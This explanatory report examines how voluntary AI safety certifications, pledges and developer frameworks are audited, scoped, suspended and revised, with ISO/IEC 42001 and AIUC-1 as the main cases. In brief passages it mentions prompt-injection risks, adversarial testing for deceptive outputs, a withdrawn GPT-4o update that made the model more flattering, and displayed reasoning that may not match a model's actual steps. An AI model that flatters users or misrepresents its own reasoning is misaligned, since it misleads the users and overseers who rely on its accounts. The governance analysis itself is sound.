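# How Voluntary AI Safety Certification and Standards Last or Lapse

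## What voluntary AI safety certification is and which schemes exist

Voluntary AI safety certification is an outside body's confirmation that an AI product, or the way a company manages its AI work, meets a published set of requirements. It is voluntary because no law requires the company to seek it. In two related practices, companies sign public safety pledges at the invitation of governments, and AI developers publish their own safety policies. These practices are all recent. ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), followed in 2025. AI products change much faster than these documents usually do, so anyone who relies on a certificate or promise soon has to ask whether it is still accurate.

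### The parties to a certificate

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001 (Anthropic, 2025). Producing such a certificate takes several organisations.

A *standard* is a published set of requirements against which someone can check a product, process or organisation. The standard in this case is ISO/IEC 42001, written by a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC (2023) describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an "AI management system", roughly the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, says that in practice a company has to assign responsibility, assess risks,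 document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge.

Anthropic is the *participant*, a company that holds a certificate under a scheme or has signed its commitments. A *scheme* is the standard or the commitments together with the rules for joining, checking, revising and leaving. Schellman Compliance, a private firm, is the *certifier*, which issues the certificate. The *assessor*, or auditor, is the person or firm that does the checking. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the certifier conducts the audit, so Schellman fills both roles; other schemes separate them. ISO issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with one, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" is a little misleading.

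*Accreditation* means that a higher body has checked a certifier's competence and independence and approved it. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, in the United States, accredits Schellman. A firm without accreditation can still audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate, and ISO cautions that such a firm is not necessarily disreputable. But the buyer then has to rely on the firm's own assurance that its work is good.

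Every certificate also has a *scope*, meaning the products, sites or activities it covers. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA. Even within its scope, a certificate covers how a company manages its AI. It does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Anthropic offered its certificate as assurance of a "strong commitment to AI safety", which is about right as long as readers don't take that commitment as proof that a model is safe.

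### Why buyers need somebody else to look

A company that buys an AI system knows far less about it than the company that built it does. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) takes two problems from the management literature on such situations. The buyer has to work out which supplier is good (selection) and whether that supplier keeps to what it agreed (monitoring).

They also sorted what the buyer cannot see into two classes. *Credence attributes* show up only as trends over many observations. For example, one rejected candidate cannot tell whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but an organisation that collects thousands of its decisions can find the pattern. *Potemkin attributes* (named after the sham villages of Russian legend) are invisible to outsiders, however hard they look. Examples are how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release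 and whether the developer followed its own ethics rules while building the system.

Outsiders could in principle check credence attributes through patient testing, but only someone with inside access can check Potemkin attributes. This seems the best argument for certification in AI, because much of what people want to know about an advanced model is what its developer did before anyone else could use it.

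NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications and information agency, argued for certification by citing ENERGY STAR, the US label for energy-efficient products, and LEED, a rating for green buildings. It said both let people act on information they could not easily gather alone. The comparison makes AI certification look somewhat easier than it is, because a second laboratory can re-measure a refrigerator's electricity use, but nobody has an equally settled measure of an AI system's safety. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development. NTIA also named credibility as a major difficulty for any new certification.

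The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) asked experts in aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and other fields how certification had developed in their industries. According to its report, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature, because principles, standards and testing methods had to develop first. CDEI doubted that voluntary AI schemes were ready to communicate trust. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval then, and Anthropic was certified under it eighteen months later.

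### Certificates, pledges and companies' own frameworks

Voluntary schemes in AI come in three forms: outside bodies certify, governments collect pledges, and developers write frameworks for themselves.

AIUC-1 is the main certification for AI agents, alongside ISO/IEC 42001 certification for management systems. It was launched by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls, which cover risks such as prompt injection, where text planted in material an agent reads gives it new instructions. Sensiba, an audit firm that has provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 and therefore an interest in its success, says that an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC accredits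 the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the accompanying insurance.

The audit market is small enough that the same firms recur. Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, was also the first authorised auditor of AIUC-1. The management-system certificate covers the organisation and AIUC-1 covers the product, and Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor holds both. In Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps towards a robust AI* (2024), an expert group similarly called for joint certifications that combine management-system and product requirements.

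Pledges to governments are *voluntary commitments*, public promises by a company about its own conduct that no certifier checks and no law requires. The White House obtained a set from seven AI companies in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it creates no new regulatory requirements.

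The accord provides for an external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet and work out standards afterwards. Dates for the first controls came in December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies have therefore signed while they are still settling the detailed requirements, whereas in certification the requirements come first. NTIA cites a warning by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues that non-binding rules are often worded so broadly that nobody can judge compliance objectively.

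A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's own document that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer writes the framework, generally decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can revise the text at will. When Anthropic announced its ISO certificate, it also mentioned a recent update to its policy, but it did not claim that Schellman had checked the company against the policy. These frameworks overlap with the Seoul commitments, because the signatories promised to publish frameworks of this kind.

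| Scheme | Who wrote it | Who checks it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management systems | A joint committee of ISO and IEC | A certifier that the participant chooses; accreditation is optional | ISO and IEC |
| AIUC-1, for AI agents | AIUC, with outside contributors | Auditors that AIUC accredits, plus AIUC's own technical tests | AIUC |
| White House (2023) and Seoul (2024) pledges | Governments together with the companies | Nobody with a formal mandate | No set procedure |
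| White House accord (September 2026) | The White House and six signatories | Each company's internal team, external auditor and board committee | No set procedure; the signatories meet to agree standards |
| Frontier safety frameworks | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer |

How a scheme *lapses*, meaning how it ends in practice through expiry, neglect, dilution or withdrawal, depends largely on who may change it. A certificate normally runs for a fixed period, so it ends on a known date if nobody renews it. A pledge may have no end date, and a signatory that stops acting on it need not tell anyone. With a framework, the more likely danger is dilution, because the developer can remove a safeguard and keep citing the document under its old name. A customer who checks only expiry dates would miss both the neglected pledge and the diluted framework.

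### Two ways for a valid certificate to fail

A certificate can be worth little even if it is in date and comes from an accredited firm. Cihon and colleagues give two reasons, using terms from research on organisations.

*Symbol-substance decoupling* is the state in which a certificate says a requirement is met and it is not. Their AI example is the company that proclaims ethics principles and enforces none of them in its products. *Means-ends decoupling* is the state in which a company meets the requirements and the purpose of the scheme is still not served. Suppose Schellman had certified a risk-assessment procedure that Anthropic's staff ignored. That would be symbol-substance decoupling. If the staff followed the procedure faithfully and it never touched the risks that mattered, that would be means-ends decoupling. (Both cases are invented; there is no evidence here of either.)

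Better checking helps prevent false certificates. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than relying only on the applicant's paperwork. They also want failure to hurt the applicant's reputation or sales. But they caution that if the assessment is too onerous, companies that would have passed may not apply.

Closer auditing doesn't fix means-ends decoupling, because an audit can only confirm that a company meets the requirements, and here the requirements are at fault. The paper describes several ways requirements can fail. A uniform rule can ignore circumstances, as when a scheme prescribes a dataset for its demographic diversity and a better dataset then appears. A rule can also move the harm elsewhere. For example, a performance standard that demands more computing power raises energy use. Or a rule can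 be so rigid that it forbids a better solution. In the dataset case, nobody cheats or makes a mistake at the start, but the rule becomes outdated as the technology changes. Means-ends decoupling is probably the default outcome for a standard that no one revises.

Some evidence suggests that certificates can reflect how companies actually behave. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place and that those practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to apply, so the studies are better evidence that a certificate can be accurate than that certification improves behavior.

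### What to keep fixed and what to revise

Cihon and colleagues also asked early on how AI certification programmes would fare as AI changed. They looked at seven programmes and proposals, ranging from a certification run by the Maltese government to a Finnish civics course. A programme designed for current AI systems may be a poor fit for later ones, and because adjusting it costs money, that does not always happen.

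The paper starts from what changes slowly. Aims such as fairness outlast any particular technique, and corporations, executives and citizens will still be involved whatever the technology looks like. The paper therefore recommends that schemes emphasise governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, which prepare people for problems that no one has yet described. Technical criteria need a built-in means of change, so the paper suggests an expert body that reviews them periodically, a research budget to inform those reviews, and a sunset clause that ends the programme unless someone updates its criteria.

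This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. When the paper was written, no AI scheme was old enough to observe, so its argument rests on research into older certifications. Malta's programme had received no applications, and a Canadian executive course in the sample had not yet run. The paper's ratings of the different types of programme are subjective, and one is inconsistent. Third-party certification of AI systems is rated "high" for symbol-substance coupling in the summary table but "medium" in the text. Governance criteria last because they are general, though the paper also lists overly abstract criteria as a cause of means-ends decoupling. For example, a company could keep up its ethics training for ten years without the training ever addressing its models' new capabilities.

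The two certifications now on offer have different emphases. ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with governance. In 2021 Cihon and colleagues complained that no programme certified the process of AI development, and hoped that ISO's early work on this management-system standard might fill the gap. A management-system certificate can stay valid even if a company replaces every product developed under that system. AIUC-1 leans towards technical testing, and Sensiba says its text changes every quarter to keep up with new capabilities, research and incidents, so two certificates issued a year apart may not cover the same requirements.

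The operator of a voluntary certification scheme has to keep it current as AI changes, hold participants to its requirements when they become expensive, and keep the results credible to people who cannot check for themselves. These tasks conflict, because tightening the requirements gives participants a reason to leave, while loosening them to keep participants gives buyers a reason to stop trusting the certificate. Most of the evidence on how to manage these tasks comes from older industries, since the oldest AI standard covered here is only about three years old.

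## Reading what a certificate covers and when it stops applying

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates run for different periods, and different events end them. A buyer can learn most of what matters from the certificate and a short email to the certifier.

A firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 must follow two sets of rules. The first, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to every certifier of management systems, whether for quality, the environment or AI. Its 2015 edition is still current, although a review of it closed in March 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, 2015). The second, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements specific to AI. ISO published it in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so the earliest certificates predate the AI-specific rules (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board reproduces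 many clauses of both documents in the checklist it uses to assess certifiers (NABCB, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, 2026).

### What to check, and in what order

1. Find out what the certifier examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns a management system, and it must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The holder may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. It may mention its certified management system in accompanying material, provided it does not imply that the certificate covers the product. A vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified chatbot" is therefore breaking the rules its certifier has to impose on it.

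2. If the certificate is for a product, look for the version. For an AI agent, that means the underlying model as well as the agent's own release number. If the certificate names neither, ask which version the assessor tested and what has changed since. A management system has no product version. The nearest equivalent is the version of the *statement of applicability*, the document in which a company sets out which of the standard's controls it applies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to give that version.

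3. Read the scope statement, then ask for the statement of applicability, because under ISO/IEC 42006 that document defines the scope. The certifier has to make sure that the scope takes in all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It also has to check that the company has assessed the risks from services outside the scope that its AI depends on, such as someone else's data centre. The holder may not imply that the certificate extends to other activities or sites.

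4. Check the edition of the standard. The certificate must identify it by revision date or number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce all cite the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, so for now this step is quick. It takes more care with AIUC-1, whose text changes every quarter.

5. Identify the certifier and look it up with the body that accredits it. The certifier's name, address and mark must appear on the certificate, but an accreditation symbol is optional. Check that the accreditation extends to AI management systems in particular, since NABCB has certifiers apply for that separately.

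6. Compare the dates. The effective date cannot be earlier than the certifier's decision, and the certificate must also show when it expires or falls due for renewal. There is one trap. If a certificate lapses for a while and the certifier later restores it, the certifier may keep the original date on the new document. In that case it must also print the expiry date of the previous cycle and the date of the renewal audit. A company "certified since 2024" may have spent part of that time uncertified, and those two dates are where the gap shows.

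7. Ask for the current status. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate long before the printed expiry date, and a PDF on a vendor's website will look the same afterwards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 obliges the certifier to disclose the status of a given certificate on request, along with the client's name, location, standard and scope. In exceptional cases the client can have some of this restricted, for instance for security reasons.

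The rules do not require certifiers to keep a public register. A certifier may publish the information on its website, but it only has to provide it when someone asks. This seems a weakness, because a buyer who already has the certificate has little reason to ask.

Where a register does exist, the reader has to check what kind of entry it holds. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs one for cloud services. Its *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) names the products and gives the dates of the first listing (April 2024) and the last update (June 2025). That is most of what a reader wants from a register, but the entry is at Level 1, which means that OpenAI filled in a questionnaire about itself.

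### What developers' scopes include and leave out

Scope can vary widely within one company. OpenAI's certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and privacy (ISO/IEC 27701) cover its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, but not the version of ChatGPT that most of the public uses. Its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 has a much broader scope that includes consumer and business products as well as models.

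The wording differs too. OpenAI "maintains certifications" in the first case and "maintains an AI Management System" in the second, and a company can run a system that follows ISO/IEC 42001 without a certifier having checked it. OpenAI puts both under the heading "Our accreditations", although accreditation is what a certifier gets. In OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), the table for enterprise products sets eight products against three audit programmes, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may still have a certificate, and the table may omit the standard because it covers management systems rather than products. A buyer should ask for the certificate itself. OpenAI's trust portal lets the public view its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and also lists an ISO statement of applicability.

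Anthropic's help centre lists its certifications, including ISO/IEC 42001, in an article that applies to commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API. Anthropic deals separately with its consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), and with Claude Code when used through them. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that the same certificates cover company work done on an employee's personal Pro account, even if the employee uses the same model as a colleague on Claude for Work.

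Salesforce's certificate page, *ISO 42001:2023*, is more specific. It lists the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI, so customers can see whether the product they bought is included.

These descriptions all name products or services but no model versions. The same is true of a Texas state certification of Claude products, granted under a different programme, which the government supplier Carahsoft has published in more detail. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* records the date it was granted, 9 April 2026, along with an expiry date and an identification number. Its entry for the API describes access to "Anthropic's Claude large language models" and explains where the service runs and what happens to customers' data. Anthropic could replace every model behind the API and the entry would still be accurate. That is reasonable in a certificate about data handling,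 but a buyer cannot learn from it whether the newest model follows harmful instructions.

### The three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001

The certification cycle normally lasts three years. *Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from the accreditation body IAS, gives the sequence of audits under ISO/IEC 17021-1: a two-stage initial audit, surveillance audits in the first and second years, and a renewal audit in the third year before the certificate expires.

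Before the audit, the certifier asks the company whether it will have to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access. Otherwise, the audit proceeds without it. The required contents of the certificate do not show whether the certifier had access to the confidential material.

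In stage 1 the assessors study the company's documents to understand how it has designed its management system, how it assesses risk and whether it is ready for the full audit. In stage 2 they check whether the company has put the system into effect and follows its own policies and procedures. This is where they should catch symbol-substance decoupling. They use interviews, observation and a review of records, and they work from samples. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the lead assessor to explain to the company that sampling leaves some uncertainty, and the audit report must include a disclaimer saying so. Buyers usually see the certificate but not the report, so they miss the disclaimer.

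Somebody who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to certify. Before that decision, the company must correct every major *nonconformity* (a failure to meet a requirement), and the certifier must verify the correction. If the certifier cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. A company can therefore be certified while it still has known minor faults that it has promised to fix.

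The first *surveillance audit*, a smaller check between certification and renewal, must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. The certifier must then carry out at least one each calendar year, except in the year of renewal. The assessors review the company's internal audits, complaint handling, response to earlier nonconformities, and any changes, but they need not reassess the whole system. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to adapt its surveillance to risks from the client's AI systems. The certifier may keep the certificate in force on the lead assessor's positive conclusion alone, so the independent decision-maker is usually not involved. If the lead assessor finds a major problem, they must call in a separate reviewer.

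Renewal requires another audit of the entire system, and the assessors also consider how it performed over the three years. The company must correct any major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before the old certificate expires. The certifier cannot extend the certificate to allow more time. Once it has expired, the certifier has six months to finish the outstanding work and restore it. After that, the company needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

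On this schedule, the certificate that Anthropic announced in January 2025 would run until about January 2028. An AI company will probably replace its whole range of models several times in that period, whereas a car maker or a hospital might change little. In the first two years, the assessors return only for the smaller checks.

### Suspension and withdrawal by the certifier

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must suspend a certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, if the company does not allow audits at the required frequency, or if the company asks for a suspension. The certificate is temporarily invalid during the suspension. DQS's *Maintenance of certifications* says that the certifier's clients cannot use the certificate, the logo or the certification statement during this time.

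A suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the company resolves the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier must restore the certificate. Otherwise, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. The company can contest the decision. DNV, a large certifier, normally gives clients 21 days to appeal under its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, and the people who handle the appeal must have taken part in neither the audit nor the original decision.

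After a withdrawal (as distinct from a holder's choice not to renew), the former holder must stop using any advertising that refers to the certification. The certifier can respond to misuse by demanding corrections, publicising the offence or going to court.

A certifier can reduce the scope of a certificate and leave the rest in force. For example, if a company certified for a chatbot, a coding assistant and an image generator keeps failing to meet the requirements for the image generator, the certifier can remove that product. The company still holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so readers will notice the change only if they compare the old scope with the new one. Revised certificates must be distinguishable from obsolete ones, but this helps only readers who know that a revision exists.

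These rules are stricter in some schemes than in others. DQS suspends an ordinary management-system certificate when the surveillance audit is late. Under IATF 16949, the car industry's quality scheme, a late surveillance audit at a manufacturing site has led straight to withdrawal since 2025. That is harsh on a supplier with a scheduling problem, but it leaves no period in which customers have to guess whether the certificate still applies. The case for the harsher rule looks fairly strong for AI, because a six-month suspension can last longer than the interval between two models.

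A more basic limit is that the certifier can only act on what it knows, and between audits much of that comes from the company. It can audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or follow up a change, but someone first has to complain or report the change.

### How AIUC-1 shortens the interval

An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the holder has technical testing done at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a company that sells AI customer-service agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the controls that require quarterly testing. The holder must appoint third parties to test how well the agent resists producing harmful outputs (bad high-risk advice, offensive content, deception and so on), outputs outside its intended task, and any other high-risk outputs the company has defined. Both accounts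 are second-hand, so a buyer who relies on these intervals should check them against the edition of AIUC-1 named on the certificate.

The certificate lasts a third as long as one for ISO/IEC 42001, and the product itself is tested at least four times as often as ISO assessors have to visit. The short term is partly necessary because a test result applies only to the agent that was tested.

Readers still need to check which agents a certificate covers and which controls it rests on. Schellman says a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest ones, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. This order is sensible, but it leaves the company's other agents uncertified while its name is already associated with AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard, says in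 *What is AIUC-1* that the controls depend on what each agent can do. An agent that only answers questions and one that can issue refunds may therefore both hold valid certificates based on different checks.

Buyers should ask for both the date and the result of the latest quarterly test, because a company could commission every test on time and still do worse in each one.

### When does a changed product need a new check?

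Every product scheme has to settle whether a certificate still applies after the product changes, and there are roughly three ways to do this. The scheme can tie the certificate to an exact version, so that the certificate doesn't cover any changed version. It can make coverage depend on how significant the change is. Or it can keep testing on a schedule and let the certificate carry over from version to version. Information security has decades of experience with the first two.

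FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and decrypt data. The US and Canadian governments jointly run the validation programme. An independent laboratory tests the module, and the certificate lists the exact versions and operating environments tested. If the vendor alters the code, the certificate does not cover the altered version until the programme has processed the change. A change that does not affect security needs little work, a limited security change needs a partial retest, and fixes for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities can take a shortened route. Certificates usually last five years and then move to a "historical" list. Agencies should not buy a module on that list for a new system, though they may decide to keep running one they already have. The US standards agency NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all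 remaining certificates under the older edition, FIPS 140-2, to the historical list.

Under the exact-version rule, when a vendor repairs a security hole in a validated module, its customers must choose between a certified version that attackers know how to break and a repaired version without a certificate. Federal agencies have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information, so the rule pushes them towards the version with the hole. Approval of a repaired version has at times taken more than a year. The shortened route for vulnerabilities reduces the problem but does not remove it, since even a fast approval takes longer than publishing a patch.

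Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, puts more weight on how significant a change is. Its certificates also apply to a particular version in a particular configuration. When the product changes, the developer writes an analysis of how the change affects security. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate without a full evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation, which can reuse some of the earlier results. Certificates under the international recognition arrangement last five years and then move to an archive.

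This makes patching easier, but it relies on the developer's own account of what it changed. Small changes can also add up, so after ten updates that are each minor compared with the previous version, the product may be very different from the one the laboratory tested.

The significance of a change is harder to judge for AI. An assessor can compare two versions of a firewall's source code and see which functions the developer touched. Further training of a language model can alter billions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell from those numbers how its behaviour has changed. The model's name can also stay the same when its behaviour changes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the model was called GPT-4o both before and after the update. A scheme that ties certificates to versions would therefore need an identifier for the exact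 model and its instructions, not just the name customers see.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification already uses a significance rule, but it applies to the management system. The company must tell its certifier without delay about anything that may affect the system's ability to meet the standard. The examples that NABCB reproduces include changes in ownership, key staff, sites and the scope of operations, and major changes to the management system and its processes, but not a new model. If Anthropic trains its next Claude under the same procedures as the last one, it may have nothing to report. It has to apply for an extension if it wants the certificate to cover a line of business outside the current scope, and the certifier can combine the extra audit with a surveillance visit.

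AIUC-1 is the closest thing in AI to a continuous testing requirement, although it requires tests only every three months. Its main advantage is that a vendor can patch an agent the day it finds a fault and keep the certificate. The disadvantage is that customers can be using a new version for weeks before anyone outside the company tests it. The certificate is also only as good as its tests, which have to keep up with what the agent can do.

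The approaches can work together. ISO's final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 describes how a scheme for certifying AI products could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid checking the same things twice. The scheme's operator could then rely on the three-year certification cycle to check the company's procedures and spend its own money on testing new releases. This looks like the best use of a management-system certificate in a field where products change every few months.

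### A worked example with GPT-5

Suppose a certifier had issued a 12-month product certificate for ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. No such certificate existed. By 9 July 2026, four weeks before it would have expired, OpenAI had released at least six more models, or about one every eight weeks, including GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

If the certificate had applied to an exact version, it would have covered only GPT-5, and OpenAI would have needed six more certifications in 48 weeks. Schellman puts a typical AIUC-1 assessment at four to eight weeks. At eight weeks each, the assessors would have worked without a break, and each model would have been certified at about the time the next one replaced it. At four weeks each, the newest model would have been uncertified for roughly half the year. OpenAI could have avoided the gaps by having each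 model assessed before release, but then every launch would have had to wait for the assessment. A customer whose contract required a certified version would have had good reason to stay on GPT-5 and miss every later improvement, as with the unpatched cryptographic module.

Under a significance rule, OpenAI would have written six impact analyses and could have faced anywhere from zero to six full rechecks, depending on how the scheme defined a major change. If any newly trained model counts as major, the result is the same as with exact versions. If only new tools, new uses or weaker safeguards count, OpenAI might have gone the whole year without a recheck. The scheme would have to settle the definition before the first release, because by the third or fourth the participant has a strong commercial interest in the answer. A workable definition would probably include a model that scores markedly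 worse on the original safety tests or can do something dangerous its predecessor could not. Identifying such models requires running tests on every release, so a good significance rule for AI still includes some testing.

Quarterly testing would have required three tests by 9 July, due no later than 7 November, 7 February and 7 May, counting from the day of issue. That is much less work than six certifications. But GPT-5.1 appeared five days after the first deadline, and GPT-5.2 succeeded it a month later. If the testers had run tests only on the deadlines, GPT-5.1 would have had no outside test while it was OpenAI's newest model, even though the certificate remained valid. Testing before each new model goes live as well as every quarter could fix this, and would have meant nine rounds in this period instead of three. That seems manageable if most of the tests are automated adversarial prompts,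 and the slower review of documents and controls can stay annual.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued on the same day would have required one surveillance audit by 7 August 2026. OpenAI might not have had to notify the certifier of any of the six releases.

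## Revising the standard while the technology changes

Testing every new release keeps a certificate accurate only while the tests cover the right problems. When they no longer do, someone has to revise the standard. ISO took more than ten years to replace the 2015 edition of ISO 14001, its environmental management standard. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, changes its tests every three years. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter.

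### The steps of a revision

A revision starts either on a scheduled date or in response to an event, such as an accident or a new capability. A fixed date is predictable, and work can begin without anyone having to argue for it first, but a scheduled review may not change the standard. ISO Quality Services' *ISO 14001:2026 has been published* (2026) puts the usual review interval for ISO standards at three to five years. When ISO 14001 came up for review in 2021, ISO left it unchanged. An event can start a revision sooner, but only if someone has the authority to call one, and participants who would have to pay for a new requirement will often argue that the event was a one-off. It seems best to allow events to trigger revisions and also set a fixed date in case none does. The sunset clause that Cihon and colleagues recommend would put some pressure on participants to act by that date.

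The next choice is who drafts the standard. ISO uses committees of experts from many countries, which are slow but hard for one company to steer. AIUC writes its own text with outside contributors, which is faster, but it also earns money from the standard. Drafters must also decide whether to prescribe a method or a result. CDEI points to aviation, where performance-based requirements state what an operator must achieve but not how. These requirements last longer because a better technique doesn't make them obsolete, but they need an agreed way to measure the result, which AI often lacks.

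Consultation takes time, but it can catch mistakes in a draft. In June and July 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, gave the public six weeks to comment on draft practices for AI in finance. AIUC's response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, pointed out that the draft relied in several places on logs of a model's displayed reasoning, while an annex to the same draft warned that this reasoning may not match the steps the model took. AIUC proposed instead recording what the agent did, including its inputs, tool calls, permissions and results. Without the consultation, the FSB might have recommended a record that gives false assurance.

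Six weeks fits into a quarterly schedule, whereas ISO's twelve-week ballot on a draft would take up almost the whole quarter. The operator also has to decide whom to approach, because companies with compliance staff will respond without being asked, but most people affected by a product won't. CDEI says consumers and affected users can determine whether a scheme succeeds, and gives the example of healthcare, where outreach programmes involve patients in the governance of medical devices.

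ISO's members vote to adopt a new edition, whereas AIUC decides for itself. Either way, readers need a record of what changed, and AIUC provides a good one. It publishes a changelog, and when it merged two requirements into others in early 2026, it kept the old numbers, marked them as retired and named the requirement that absorbed each one. A buyer with an older audit report can still work out what its numbers refer to.

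Adoption does not update anyone's certificate, so the operator also needs a transition period. ISO published ISO 14001:2026 on 15 April 2026, and UKAS's *EMS ISO 14001:2026 transition* (2026), a bulletin from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, sets out the steps that follow:

1. Certifiers must send UKAS evidence by 31 December 2026 that they can audit against the new edition. UKAS will finish deciding on them by 30 April 2027. If a certifier issues a certificate to the new edition before UKAS has approved it, the certificate counts as unaccredited.
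2. Certifiers must stop issuing new certificates to the 2015 edition by 31 October 2027.
3. They must move all existing customers to the new edition by 30 April 2029.

A three-year transition matches the three-year certification cycle, so most holders can switch at an audit that was already due. In its guide *ISO 14001 Certification Environmental Management Systems*, the certifier ERM CVS offers to combine the transition with a scheduled audit. The earlier cut-off for new certificates is worth copying because it limits how long newcomers can opt for the old edition when it is easier. A company can still obtain its first certificate in October 2027 under an edition that ISO replaced eighteen months earlier.

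The transition rules should come out with the new edition, but those for ISO 14001:2026 did not. According to ANSI's *ISO 14001:2026 key changes and how to prepare*, the international accreditation body Global ACI sets the transition period. NSAI, the Irish standards body, was still waiting for the rules after the new edition had appeared, and gave its clients an indicative deadline of 15 April 2029, about two weeks before the UKAS date.

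Finally, the operator has to decide what happens to certificates already issued. It can let each one run to its expiry date, which is fair to a participant that has just paid for an audit and does little harm if certificates last only a year. It can set one deadline for everyone to switch to the new edition, as with ISO 14001. A company certified to the 2015 edition in October 2027 would normally keep its certificate until October 2030, but it has to switch by April 2029. Or the operator can leave old results in place and show how old they are, as Euro NCAP does.

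### ISO 14001, Euro NCAP and AIUC-1 compared

| | ISO 14001 | Euro NCAP | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between editions | More than ten years (2015 to 2026) | Three years | Three months |
| Can participants plan for the next change? | They know when a review is due, but not whether it will change anything | Yes, the dates run to 2032 | Yes, but the next text is at most a quarter away |
| Old certificates or ratings | All holders switch within three years | Ratings carry a year and expire | Certificates expire after 12 months |

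The long wait for a new edition of ISO 14001 produced a modest revision. UKAS calls the changes mostly minor compared with previous revisions and estimates that checking a certifier's readiness will take it at least 1.75 days. ISO Quality Services calls the same edition the most significant revision in over a decade, and ERM CVS describes a "material shift". Both companies sell services related to the standard, so UKAS's assessment is probably more reliable. Slow revision may suit a field where the basic task of managing waste, emissions and suppliers changes little. But counting the transition period, a company can hold a valid certificate to the 2015 edition more than thirteen years after ISO published it.

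ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023. If ISO treated it the same way, a new edition would appear in mid-2034 and the last certificates to the current edition would end in mid-2037. ISO may well move faster for AI, but a review cycle alone would not prevent such a delay, because each review can end with no change.

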